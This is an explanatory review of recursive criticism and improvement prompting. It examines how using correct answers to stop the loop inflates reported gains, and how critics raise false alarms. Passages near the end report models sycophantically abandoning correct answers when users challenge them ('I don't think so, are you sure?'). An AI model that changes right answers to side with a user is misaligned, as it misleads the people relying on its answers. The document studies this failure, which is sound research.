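# Recursive criticism and improvement prompting without external feedback, and when it fails to beat zero-shot prompting

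## How the method works and what counts as external feedback

Recursive criticism and improvement (RCI) is a way of prompting a large language model to revise its own work. The model answers a question, looks for problems in the answer, and writes a new answer that addresses them. The steps can repeat. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) introduced the method mainly to get models to operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, and also tested it on arithmetic and commonsense questions. On those questions, RCI raised scores when the known correct answers were used to decide when the loop should stop. When they weren't used, it lowered scores on most of the same tests. The results therefore depend heavily on what information the loop receives from outside the model.

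### Prompting without a loop

Recursive criticism and improvement is usually compared with zero-shot prompting, in which the user gives the model a task with no worked examples ("shots") and takes its first answer. Kim and colleagues illustrate zero-shot prompting with a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Valerie earns $5,000 a month, which is half of what her brother earns. Their mother earns twice what Valerie and her brother earn combined. The task is to find the total of all three incomes. The brother earns $10,000 and the mother $30,000, so the answer is $45,000. In the illustration, the model calculates each income correctly but gives the mother's $30,000 as the total.

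In few-shot prompting, the user places a few solved problems of the same kind before the new one. The model itself does not change. The examples give it more text to continue from and show what a good answer looks like.

Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. In the few-shot version, the prompt includes solved problems with their working; in the zero-shot version, the user adds only the sentence "Let's think step by step". Both versions still arrive at $30,000 for Valerie's family, but this is weak evidence because Kim and colleagues present the case as an illustration of RCI, not as a measurement. The plain zero-shot answer also contains some working, although the prompt didn't ask for it. With models trained for conversation, zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompting are less distinct than their definitions suggest.

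### The RCI loop

RCI starts from an ordinary first answer, here the $30,000. The next prompt is "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and the model writes a criticism. The model is then told, "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer". Its input at this step must include the question, the first answer and the criticism, because it has access only to the text it is given. In Valerie's case, the criticism was that the sum should include Valerie, her brother and their mother. The revised answer works through the incomes again and reaches $45,000.

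That criticism is rather loose, since it does not identify whose money the first answer left out. Kim and colleagues describe the mistake as adding only Valerie's and her brother's money, but that sum would have been $15,000. The $30,000 answer actually left out Valerie and her brother. The revision was still correct, but the criticism served more as a reason to recheck the addition than as a diagnosis of the error.

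The wording of the criticism prompt also matters, because it assumes the answer has problems. A model that follows it literally has to name a fault even when the answer is correct. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) also tried more neutral wordings in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a critical re-examination of RCI and similar methods. One of these begins "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect".

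In explicit RCI, the version described above, the model writes a criticism that then goes into the prompt for the revision. In implicit RCI, the model updates its output directly without writing a criticism, using a prompt that only indicates something it should take into account. For example, one of the prompts for the computer agent is "Considering the output on the webpage, the specific instruction should be", which the model completes with a new command. An explicit round takes two further calls to the model, while an implicit round takes one.

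Both forms remain in use. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) have the model answer and then revise its answer for logic puzzles and word games. For longer reasoning questions, they add a criticism step in between because they think it can reveal specific gaps in the reasoning before the model revises.

A loop also needs a rule for stopping. Kim and colleagues name three possibilities, which can be combined:

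- feedback arrives from the environment in which the model is working;
- the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds that the experimenter fixed beforehand;
- the output meets some rule of thumb.

For computer tasks, the model could rewrite a command up to three times, until the system could execute it. For reasoning questions, it had at most two rounds, and the loop ended earlier if its answer matched the known correct one. Ending the loop this way is label stopping, which papers also describe as using oracle labels. Without labels, the model itself may have to decide whether to keep its answer, as Huang and colleagues point out.

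### Earlier work on self-critique

The idea of having a model criticise its own text is slightly older than RCI. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI on criticisms that people had written, chiefly of summaries that cover one topic in a longer passage. Their aim was to help human evaluators notice flaws that they would otherwise miss. They defined each task by what goes in and what comes out. With Q for the question, A for an answer and C for a criticism, the main ones are:

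- critique: Q, A → C
- conditional refinement: Q, A, C → A
- direct refinement: Q, A → A

In explicit RCI, the model critiques its output and then uses the critique to refine it. In implicit RCI, the model refines its output directly. RCI relies on prompts alone, whereas the OpenAI models learned to critique and refine from human demonstrations.

Saunders and colleagues also trained their models to estimate whether an answer contained any flaw, a task that RCI lacks. They made this a separate task because their critic had to produce a criticism even of a perfect answer. They could then use the estimate to decide whether to ask for a criticism. In the reasoning tests of Kim and colleagues, that decision is based on the list of correct answers.

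Saunders and colleagues also argue in this paper that a model may be able to critique its own mistakes because recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, just as checking a solution to a puzzle is easier than finding one. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat this as a hypothesis that holds only for certain tasks, and most of the later dispute is arguably about this hypothesis.

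In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic prompted a model to criticize and revise its own responses. They gave it a request designed to draw out harmful content, asked it to identify how its response was harmful, and then asked it to rewrite the response without the harmful parts. They drew each pair of instructions at random from a set of 16 written principles and could repeat the procedure several times. The model sometimes wrote a criticism when asked for a revision, or the reverse, so they added worked examples of both. They also tried asking for the revision directly, without a criticism.

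Bai and colleagues used almost the same loop as RCI, but they used the revised responses to train a later model, while Kim and colleagues take the revision as the answer. Bai and colleagues' request for criticism also listed the kinds of fault to look for, whereas RCI asks for "problems" of any sort.

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) use the term "self-correction" more loosely in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They added an instruction to avoid stereotypes to a question, and in one condition had the model first write about how it might follow the instruction. The model never criticises or revises an earlier answer, so there is no loop. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) disputes that the ability is really the model's own, based on tests of behaviour and an analysis of the models' internal states.

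Kim and colleagues cite all three of these works. They present their contribution as using self-critique to improve reasoning, with only a general request to find problems. They also acknowledge Self-Refine, a method from around the same time in which a model repeatedly comments on its own text and revises it.

### Signals a loop may receive

External feedback is any information about an output's quality that comes from outside the model. It may come from people, other models, software tools or reference works, and some of it reveals much more than the rest. The table lists the main signals from strongest to weakest, ending with no external feedback.

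| Signal | Information it carries | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Whether the output is right and, if shown, what the right output is | Where the reasoning went wrong |
| A task reward | Whether the attempt as a whole succeeded | Which step failed |
| A test or tool result | Whether the output agrees with a particular check | Faults that the check does not cover, and errors in the check |
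| A check that a command is well formed | Whether the system can read the command | Whether it is the right command |
| A view of the current screen | The situation in which the next action has to work | Whether that action serves the task |
| Nothing | None beyond the task and the model's own text | Everything the model cannot work out for itself |

The correct answer can enter a loop in several ways. An experimenter may put it in the prompt. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) does this with small models, on the grounds that a model that cannot find its errors when shown the answer is unlikely to find them without it. The experimenter may instead tell the model only whether its answer is right or wrong, or keep the correct answer out of the prompt and use it only to decide when to stop. Kamoi and colleagues distinguish the last two uses. They classify RCI as using the correct answer as a stopping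 condition, and Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes itself notes after failed attempts, as using it as feedback.

Task rewards are common when a model acts in an environment. The agent in *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (2023) reconsiders its past actions after it receives a negative signal such as "failed" or "no change". It must then identify on its own which actions to replace.

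Feedback from tests and tools varies in reliability. If a programming task comes with unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what the program should do, running them is almost as reliable as comparing the program with the correct answer, and it also produces an error message that points towards the fault. Huang and colleagues call the code executor in this situation the perfect verifier. But often no such tests exist and a model has to write them. *ExeCRE* (2026), a paper on correcting generated code, reports that ConTested, a method that relies on model-written tests, often flags correct programs as faulty. Test results therefore rank below the correct answer, although a thorough set of tests can come very close to it.

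The check for well-formed commands is much weaker. Kim and colleagues' computer agent may issue only commands that match certain patterns, such as an instruction to click on a named element of a page. If a command matches none of them, the next prompt includes a notice of the failure and a request for a command that does match. A well-formed command to click the wrong button still passes. The check nonetheless counts as external feedback because the patterns, not the model, determine which commands pass.

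The view of the screen is the doubtful item in the list, because whether it counts as external feedback depends on when the model sees it and which output is being assessed. If the model had the page when it drafted a command, the same page is part of the task and adds no information about whether the draft is right. Once the system has carried out the command, the page may change, and the new page is evidence of what the command did.

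### Intrinsic self-correction

Huang and colleagues defined intrinsic self-correction as a model's attempt to correct its first response using only its own capabilities. Kamoi and colleagues made this definition more precise by requiring the same model and the same information for the first response and the correction. Stav and colleagues checked their prompts against this requirement. Their revision prompt could contain the original task and the model's own previous response, but no new facts about the task, no hidden labels and no constraints absent from the first prompt.

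A loop can be called intrinsic if it meets three conditions. The same model writes the answer, any criticism and the revision. Every prompt contains only the original task, the model's own earlier text and instructions that do not vary with the quality of the answer. No outside information about the answer determines whether the loop starts, continues or stops, or which version is final. A fixed number of rounds meets the third condition because the experimenter chooses it before seeing any answers.

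One way to test a loop for hidden labels is to replace the list of correct answers with a false one and run the loop again with the same random choices. In an intrinsic loop, the model would write exactly the same words, and only the score would change. In symbols, P(a | q, y) = P(a | q), where q is the question, y is the listed answer and a is the final answer. A loop that uses a calculator or a search engine would also pass this test, even though either tool brings in information from outside the model.

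A revision can be intrinsic even if the task provides external feedback at other points. Stav and colleagues include Wordle and Hangman, which respond to every guess, among their tasks. These responses come between turns, so they are available for both the draft of the next guess and its revision. The revision is intrinsic because the model receives nothing new from the game between the draft and the revision.

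Methods that only appear to be free of external feedback are more troublesome. In the reasoning tests of Kim and colleagues, for example, the experimenters compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop at a match. The model was therefore asked to find problems only when its answer was wrong. If it had answered $45,000 straight away, it would not have been asked. Someone who read only the two prompts would take the loop for an intrinsic one, because neither contains the correct answer or any hint of it. The swap test reveals the feedback, because the loop would have ended at the first answer if the list had given $30,000 as correct. Kim and colleagues describe the arrangement in the main text, and in an appendix they classify the correct label as a source of feedback.

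The other case covers methods that hide the correct answer but still reveal whether the model's answer was right. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024), agents reflect on a wrong answer and then try again. The experimenters remove all answer letters and answer texts from the reflection, but the agents are still told that they answered incorrectly. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses a similar set-up. Its prompt forbids the reflecting model to state or imply the correct answer, but the experimenters call on that model only after a failed trial. Sometimes the prompt's wording alone reveals the error, as in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), where one prompt opens by telling the model that it has attempted the question before and failed.

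How much such a verdict helps depends on the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, learning that one answer is wrong reveals the right one. With five options, a model that can see its failed choices raises its chance of guessing correctly from one in five to one in four after one failure, and to one in two after three. Even if the experimenters hide the failed choices, a second attempt can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, because the model retries only wrong answers.

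## The stopping rule: results with and without the correct answers

Kim and colleagues ran RCI on reasoning questions with and without using the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the gap between the scores indicates roughly how much those answers contributed.

### How label stopping protects correct answers

Under label stopping, a program compares each answer with the correct one before the model is asked to find any problems. Two problems that Huang and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, show why this matters. In one, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, at $2 a bag, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. The model deducted the absent guests twice and answered $18. When asked to find problems, it reported a mistake and changed its answer to $24, which is right. In the other problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts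 cost $5, and the model must find the cost of 30 days' supply. It answered $75, which is right. When asked to find problems, it reported a mistake in the daily cost and changed its answer to $37.50.

Label stopping would not have changed the run on Christina's problem, because $18 does not match the list of correct answers. It would have stopped the run on Terry's problem at $75, before the model criticised its answer.

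RCI revises only wrong answers here, so its final score can't be lower than the score of the first answers, however poor the criticism is. It beats zero-shot prompting on a test if it corrects even one answer. An improvement on every test is therefore almost guaranteed, and only the size of the gain is evidence about the model.

### The results of Kim and colleagues

Kim and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on eight datasets. They set the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose the most probable next word every time, so the same prompt should give nearly the same answer on every run. Six of the datasets contain arithmetic problems (GSM8K, MultiArith, AddSub, SVAMP, SingleEq and AQuA). The other two contain commonsense questions, with five options in CommonSenseQA and yes-or-no answers in StrategyQA.

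When a program checked RCI's answers against the correct ones and allowed at most two rounds of revision, RCI beat zero-shot prompting on all eight benchmarks. On GSM8K, RCI scored 85.43%, compared with 77.95% for zero-shot prompting, 82.28% for zero-shot chain-of-thought and 80.31% for few-shot chain-of-thought. But the comparison with chain-of-thought was unequal, because chain-of-thought had one attempt at each question, whereas RCI had up to three and the program picked out a correct one if there was one.

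In an appendix, Kim and colleagues report that RCI's score fell on seven of the eight datasets when it ran without the labels. On GSM8K it dropped to 72.83%, about five points below zero-shot prompting and more than nine below zero-shot chain-of-thought. So RCI beat chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K only when it alone had access to the correct answers. Without the labels, adding RCI to the chain-of-thought answers lowered those scores too.

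The 12.6-point gap between the two GSM8K results also gives an estimate of how much the labels raised accuracy. If both runs produced the same revisions, as they more or less should at temperature 0, the gap consists of the roughly one in eight questions on which the model gave the right answer at some stage and then replaced it with a wrong one.

Kim and colleagues describe RCI without labels as matching zero-shot prompting on half of the eight tests. The figures barely support this. Scores fell on seven tests, so at least three of the four supposed matches were falls. Calling a small fall a match is reasonable if it is within sampling error, which depends on how many questions each test contained.

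### Sample size and sampling error

Kim and colleagues do not state how many questions they used, but it was probably 254. Nearly all of their percentages correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 254, assuming they sometimes cut off the last decimal instead of rounding it. On GSM8K, for example, 77.95% is 198 out of 254, 85.43% is 217 and 72.83% is 185. Only about one in 25 percentages with two decimals would fit by chance. The one exception is a score of 89.88% on AddSub in the chain-of-thought comparison, which may be a misprint.

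The experimenters probably used 254 questions from every dataset. AQuA's standard test set has 254 questions and GSM8K's has 1,319, so they may have cut the larger sets to the size of the smallest. The calculations below depend on this inference.

The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.6 percentage points for a score of 78% on 254 questions. Another draw of questions from the same source could easily move the score by two or three points. A difference between two scores has to be even larger to be distinguishable from chance, because both scores vary. The table applies the usual 95% criterion to the main results without labels, treating the two scores in each row as separate measurements.

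| Test and first prompt | First answers | After RCI without labels | Correct answers lost, out of 254 | Drop in points | Drop needed to exceed sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, zero-shot | 77.95% | 72.83% | 13 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| GSM8K, zero-shot chain-of-thought | 82.28% | 74.40% | 20 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, few-shot chain-of-thought | 80.31% | 71.65% | 22 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| MultiArith, zero-shot | 94.48% | 86.61% | 20 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
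| CommonSenseQA, zero-shot | 64.56% | 46.06% | 47 | 18.5 | 8.5 |

Four of the five drops pass. The zero-shot drop on GSM8K, which is the natural one to quote beside the headline gain, does not.

This test is a little crude, because both scores come from the same questions. A sharper test would count the answers that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right, then calculate how likely such an uneven split would be by chance. The percentages give only the difference between the two counts, but in some cases that is enough. On MultiArith, the model got only 14 questions wrong at first. Even if revision had corrected all 14, it must have made 34 right answers wrong, and a split of 34 to 14 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The same reasoning applies to CommonSenseQA. Both drops are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, whatever the exact counts, provided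 that the sample size is right and that the loop started from the same answers as the zero-shot test.

The GSM8K result is less clear. With labels, revision corrected 19 answers. Without labels, there was a net loss of 13, so if revision corrected the same 19, it must also have made 32 correct answers wrong. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance a little less than one time in ten. If revision corrected fewer than 19, the evidence for a real loss is stronger.

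With 254 questions, losses of only a few points can't be distinguished from no change, so Kim and colleagues can call them matches in that sense. But this doesn't show that the loop had no effect on those tests. If revision had no overall effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, scores would fall on seven or more of eight tests about one time in 28.

Inconsistent zero-shot baselines are another source of error, which a larger sample would not remove. The zero-shot score for SingleEq is 86.61% in the main comparison and 91.34% in the comparison with chain-of-thought prompting, a difference of 12 questions. The zero-shot score for StrategyQA also differs between the results with labels and those without. At temperature 0, the same model and prompt should not produce a gap as large as the one on SingleEq, so the prompts may have differed, or the model may have changed between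 runs. Huang and colleagues point out that the published code for RCI calls a version of gpt-3.5-turbo that OpenAI kept updating. The 4.7-point gap on SingleEq is almost as large as the zero-shot drop on GSM8K, so the broad pattern in the results is more trustworthy than any single difference of five points or less.

### The replication by Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger samples and a second model. They tested GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K and 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA, and GPT-4 on a random sample of 200 from each. They also included 100 questions from HotpotQA, which the models had to answer by combining several facts from memory. For GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, they kept the prompts of Kim and colleagues and added instructions about answer format. They allowed at most two rounds and set the temperature to 1, the default,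 so their models' answers varied more between attempts.

They first used the labels to stop the loop, then removed that rule and changed nothing else. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Model and test | First answers | With labels, up to two rounds | Without labels, one round | Without labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
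| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

With labels, the loop repaired about 35% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers on GSM8K, close to the 34% in Kim and colleagues' original experiment. There is little reason to doubt that the original gains occurred as reported, and the disagreement is about how to interpret them.

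Without labels, all six scores were lower after two rounds than before. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell the most. It halved after one round, so the model must have abandoned at least half of its correct answers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options in CommonSenseQA, which often seem relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems can push it towards another option. The score rose a few points in the second round but stayed far below where it began.

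Most of the other drops are too small, given the number of questions, to be clear evidence of harm. GPT-3.5 lost 1.2 points on GSM8K, which is within sampling error even with 1,319 questions. GPT-4 lost four answers out of 200 on CommonSenseQA and six out of 100 on HotpotQA. Its loss on GSM8K is stronger evidence, because its wrong answers rose from nine to 22 after two rounds. The replication therefore has two clear losses and four results compatible with no effect, with no sign of a gain in any of the six.

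The GSM8K results for GPT-3.5 are also consistent with each other. Kim and colleagues found a drop of 5.1 points and Huang and colleagues found a drop of 1.2, but the difference is well within the uncertainty of Kim and colleagues' smaller experiment. Huang and colleagues' figure is the better estimate for that model and prompt because it comes from a larger sample.

The result can also depend on the version of the model. Huang and colleagues chose the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo because the March version almost always judged its first answer to be correct when given the prompt from the RCI paper. Without labels, a model that always approves its first answer gets the same score after RCI as before. An unchanged score may therefore mean that the model never revised its answers, or that its corrections and new mistakes cancelled out.

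Other researchers found similar results at the time. *CRITIC* (2023), a paper on letting models check their answers with outside tools, includes a test of its loop without them. Across several tasks and models, this version improved answers modestly or made them worse. All of these experiments used models from 2023, and later evidence is more mixed. In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that prompting alone had worked only on tasks exceptionally suited to self-correction, but that large-scale fine-tuning (further training of the model) could make self-correction work.

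### How much of the gain comes from the labels

Huang and colleagues tested how much a model adds to a loop that uses the labels to stop at the correct answer. They kept the stopping rule but replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the remaining options. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so two guesses correct half of all wrong answers on average, and four guesses correct all of them.

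Two random guesses would raise the score of GPT-3.5's first answers to 87.9%, while the model's own revisions raised it to 89.7%. For GPT-4, guessing would raise the score to 91.0%, while the model's revisions raised it to 85.5%. GPT-4 corrected only seven of its 36 wrong answers, whereas guessing would correct 18 on average.

The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage. The guessing program never returns to an option that has failed, while the model receives only a request to find problems and may keep its answer. GPT-4's figure may be low partly because it tends to keep its answers, which would be an advantage in a loop without labels. Still, the comparison shows that label stopping can produce a large gain without any ability to recognise or correct mistakes.

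The same calculation applies to the original experiment. Two random guesses would add almost 18 points to the zero-shot score of 64.56% that Kim and colleagues report for CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues put the gain from RCI on that dataset at around 15 points. On StrategyQA, reversing every rejected answer would raise the score to 100% after one round.

Arithmetic problems have no short list of options, so random guesses would hardly ever be right. Huang and colleagues concede that a similar random-guessing baseline might not exist for GSM8K, although they think the same reasoning applies. The gain on GSM8K is better evidence that revision can produce correct answers, because a third of the wrong answers became right within two rounds, and a model cannot do that by elimination. The experiment does not test whether the model could have told which answers needed revising.

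On HotpotQA, Huang and colleagues count an answer as right only if it exactly matches the listed one. A loop that stops when the answer matches the label will therefore reject a correct answer that is worded differently and give the model another try. Some of GPT-4's ten-point gain may come from matching the listed wording, though it is impossible to tell from the scores alone.

### The argument over label stopping

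The best argument for label stopping is that it measures the most a loop could achieve with perfect judgement about when to stop. Suppose the model produces a first answer and two revisions. Any stopping rule has to settle on one of the three, so it can succeed only if at least one is right. Label stopping succeeds whenever at least one is right, so no other rule can do better on the same series of answers.

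In Kim and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, using the correct answers to decide when to stop gave an upper bound of 85.43%, while always taking the first answer gave 77.95%. A stopping rule that uses no labels is useful only if it beats the first-answer score. Running the loop without labels gave 72.83%, so the model failed to achieve the possible gain on its own.

The bound is nearly attainable for programming problems with thorough unit tests. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who already knows an answer may want a model to work out the reasoning behind it or look for other solutions.

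They object that, for ordinary questions, a person who has the correct answer doesn't need the model. As they write in a footnote, "If we already know the answer, why do we need to do this?" A user with a mathematics problem has no answer key to check the output against, so the relevant score for that user is the one measured without the correct answers.

Kamoi and colleagues call self-correction methods that use the correct answers "unrealistic" because those answers are unavailable in real applications, and they name the RCI paper as an example. They distinguish three questions about self-correction: whether models can correct themselves using only their own abilities, whether they can improve on their best possible first answers using external information, and whether the final answers are better than those of other methods. In their view, experiments that use the correct answers cannot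 answer any of these questions.

This seems right about claims of success but too strong as a general rule. A low upper bound is good evidence that a loop won't work, even though a high one doesn't establish that it will. With GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, for example, two rounds with a perfect stopping signal corrected only three of the model's 74 wrong answers. Better judgement of its own answers could not have improved that loop much, because the revisions so rarely contained the right answer. On GSM8K the revisions often did, and the obstacle was that the model also gave up answers that were already right. Huang and colleagues regard preventing such changes as the key to successful self-correction, and label stopping assumes that this problem has been solved.

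Labels can also influence a result after an experimenter has removed them from the loop. Someone might try a dozen criticism prompts on a benchmark and report the best score. No prompt would contain a correct answer and no label would stop the loop, but the experimenter would have used the labels to choose the method. Huang and colleagues accept that such a search could well find a prompt that raises the score on a particular benchmark. They do not count the result as intrinsic self-correction, because the search draws on feedback from people or from solved examples. The experimenter could instead have used the same labels to improve the first prompt, which might have given a better result without extra calls to the model. Choosing the number of rounds after seeing the scores has the same flaw. In the replication, GPT-3.5 did better on CommonSenseQA after two rounds than after one, while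 GPT-4 did worse on GSM8K, so an experimenter who picked the better figure for each would again be using the labels.

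## The criticism step: false alarms and missed errors

Without the correct answers, the loop relies entirely on the model's own criticism to determine which answers to keep. A false alarm may lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When the criticism misses an error, nothing prompts the model to correct it. Changing the prompt to reduce one of these failures often increases the other.

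### The critic's error table

A critic is in effect a classifier, a procedure that sorts answers into sound and faulty. Its verdicts have four possible outcomes.

| | Critic approves the answer | Critic reports a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | Correct approval | False alarm |
| Answer is wrong | Missed error | Detected error |

Kim and colleagues call false alarms "false negative critics". In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for the whole loop, between a model's ability to keep correct answers and its ability to fix wrong ones.

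A critic's false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct answers in which it reports a problem. Its detection rate, d, is the share of wrong answers in which it reports a problem, so it misses the remaining 1 − d. A critic that reported problems at random would have equal rates, so the difference d − f measures how well a critic separates wrong answers from right ones, regardless of how often it reports problems overall.

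A critic's accuracy alone may not show how often it raises false alarms or misses errors. *LUMOS* (2026), a paper on tracing models' knowledge back to their training data, defines self-verification accuracy as the share of verdicts that are correct, and reports it alongside more detailed measures. In the replication by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 95.5% of its GSM8K problems on the first attempt. A critic that approved every answer would be 95.5% accurate but would miss every error.

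The value of an alarm also depends on how good the first answers are. If a share p of them is correct, the share of alarms that point to a real error is (1 − p)d / ((1 − p)d + pf). Suppose a critic detects 80% of errors (d = 0.8) and faults 5% of correct answers (f = 0.05). On GSM8K, where 75.9% of GPT-3.5's first answers were correct, 84% of the critic's alarms would be real for GPT-3.5, but only 43% would be for GPT-4. As models improve, their critics need lower false-alarm rates to keep the same share of alarms real.

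### How the request for criticism is worded

RCI's request for criticism presupposes that the answer has problems. If a model always reported some when asked, its doing so would not indicate whether the answer was wrong. Real models report problems only some of the time. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine et al., 2024) gives an example in which a model has to choose where one can find a snake in tall grass. It picks "field". When asked to find problems, it notes that snakes also live in forests, but still calls "field" the correct answer. When told to improve its answer based on the problems it found, it switches to "tropical forest". The request for a revision did at least as much harm as the request for criticism, because it also presupposes a fault.

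Huang and colleagues tried three more neutral requests on GPT-4-Turbo and on Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta. They used 200 questions from each dataset and set the temperature to 0. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after one round, with the score after two rounds in brackets.

| Request for criticism | GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | Llama-2, GSM8K | Llama-2, CommonSenseQA |
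|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 91.5 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Assume the answer could be right or wrong, and report serious problems | 88.0 (90.0) | 81.5 (83.0) | 43.5 (36.5) | 37.5 (36.5) |
| Determine whether the answer is correct, and find problems if it is wrong | 90.0 (90.0) | 74.5 (81.0) | 46.5 (30.5) | 26.0 (37.0) |
| Verify whether the answer is correct, and explain | 91.0 (91.0) | 81.5 (83.5) | 58.0 (41.5) | 24.0 (43.0) |

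All 24 revised scores are lower than the scores of the first answers. After one round on GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo got between one and seven fewer questions right, depending on the wording of the prompt, so the best wording left its score practically unchanged. But no wording was best everywhere. The request to verify and explain lowered Llama-2's score the least on GSM8K, yet on CommonSenseQA it lowered the same model's score from 64% to 24% in one round, when guessing among the five options would score 20%.

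These tests did not include the original RCI wording. Liu and colleagues tested that wording on the same version of GPT-4-Turbo, and the GSM8K score fell from 94.5% to 89.5%. Neutral wording therefore seems to reduce the loss, but the comparison is rough because the two papers' first-answer scores differ by three points.

A more recent experiment, reported in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), had a similar result. Zhang gave 11 open-weight models five different instructions for revising the same first answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. One instruction was neutral, two encouraged the model to keep its answer, and two encouraged it to switch. All five lowered accuracy on average, and the neutral one lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch caused more additional errors than additional corrections.

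An instruction can also suppress criticism almost entirely. For arithmetic, Zhang used a cautious prompt that told the model to keep its previous answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. OLMo-3-7B, which had solved 533 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, kept its answer every time it gave a clear verdict. In the other 432 cases, the program kept the answer by default. This critic raised no false alarms and found none of the errors.

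### Challenging a model's answer

An experiment that varies the pressure on the model shows the trade-off most clearly. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. They ran 67,640 conversations across seven tasks and five challenges. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

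The models write no criticism here, but a changed answer can serve as a rough alarm. All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so the alarm was somewhat informative. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. GPT-3.5 changed 79.7% and 54.9%, a slightly larger difference but a far higher rate of false alarms. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points for GPT-4 and by 19.7 for GPT-3.5.

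| Challenge | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 30.6% | 21.4% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 36.4% | 24.8% | −8.1 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 68.9% | 54.4% | −22.9 |

Adding "I don't think so" roughly doubled both rates, even though it gave the models no evidence about which answers were wrong, since every answer received the same challenge. Laban and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user. The added words mostly made the models more willing to change their answers, and did much less to help them identify the wrong ones.

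Simply asking a model whether it is sure can make it abandon a correct answer, much as contradicting it can. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed every BoolQ answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." GPT-3.5 overturned 34.0% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B overturned 58.8%. The rates were lower for models trained to reason at length before answering, at 13.2% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell for all nine models tested.

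Zhang and colleagues also estimated, at each layer of the Llama models, whether the model leaned towards the right or the wrong answer. This leaning switched more often after the challenge (a rate of 14.1%) than for the first answer (8.3%). In Llama-3-8B, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong" produced very similar patterns. This is good evidence that small models may treat a request for review as a denial, but it doesn't show whether larger models do.

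The same researchers repeated the challenge for ten rounds. GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. Because it could only answer "yes" or "no", it kept returning to answers it had already abandoned, so it is hard to interpret each change as the discovery of an error. They also removed parts of the prompt to see which most influenced the final answer. When a model overturned a correct answer, the request for revision tended to influence it more than the question did. They report that repeating the question after the request reduces these failures.

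In *Confidence Matters* (2024), Loka Li and colleagues asked models whether they were confident, to explore whether confidence is a better guide to when a model should revise. Zhang and colleagues object that this question yields only a qualitative answer, so they measured confidence inside the network. Asking "Are you confident?" also challenges the model, so its reply may reflect the wording of the question as well as its certainty about its answer.

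### Reported gains from neutral prompts

Liu and colleagues argue that models do have intrinsic self-correction, and that earlier failures came from two avoidable choices, biased prompts and a temperature above zero. They compared three sets of prompts on four models and six datasets, all at temperature 0. The first set used the RCI wording, the second asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and the third avoided those words and asked whether the response was the most appropriate one. With the third set, the average score rose for all four models.

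| Model | First answers | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | "Most appropriate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.84% | 69.07% | 73.50% | 75.93% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.09% | 80.52% | 86.66% | 89.65% |
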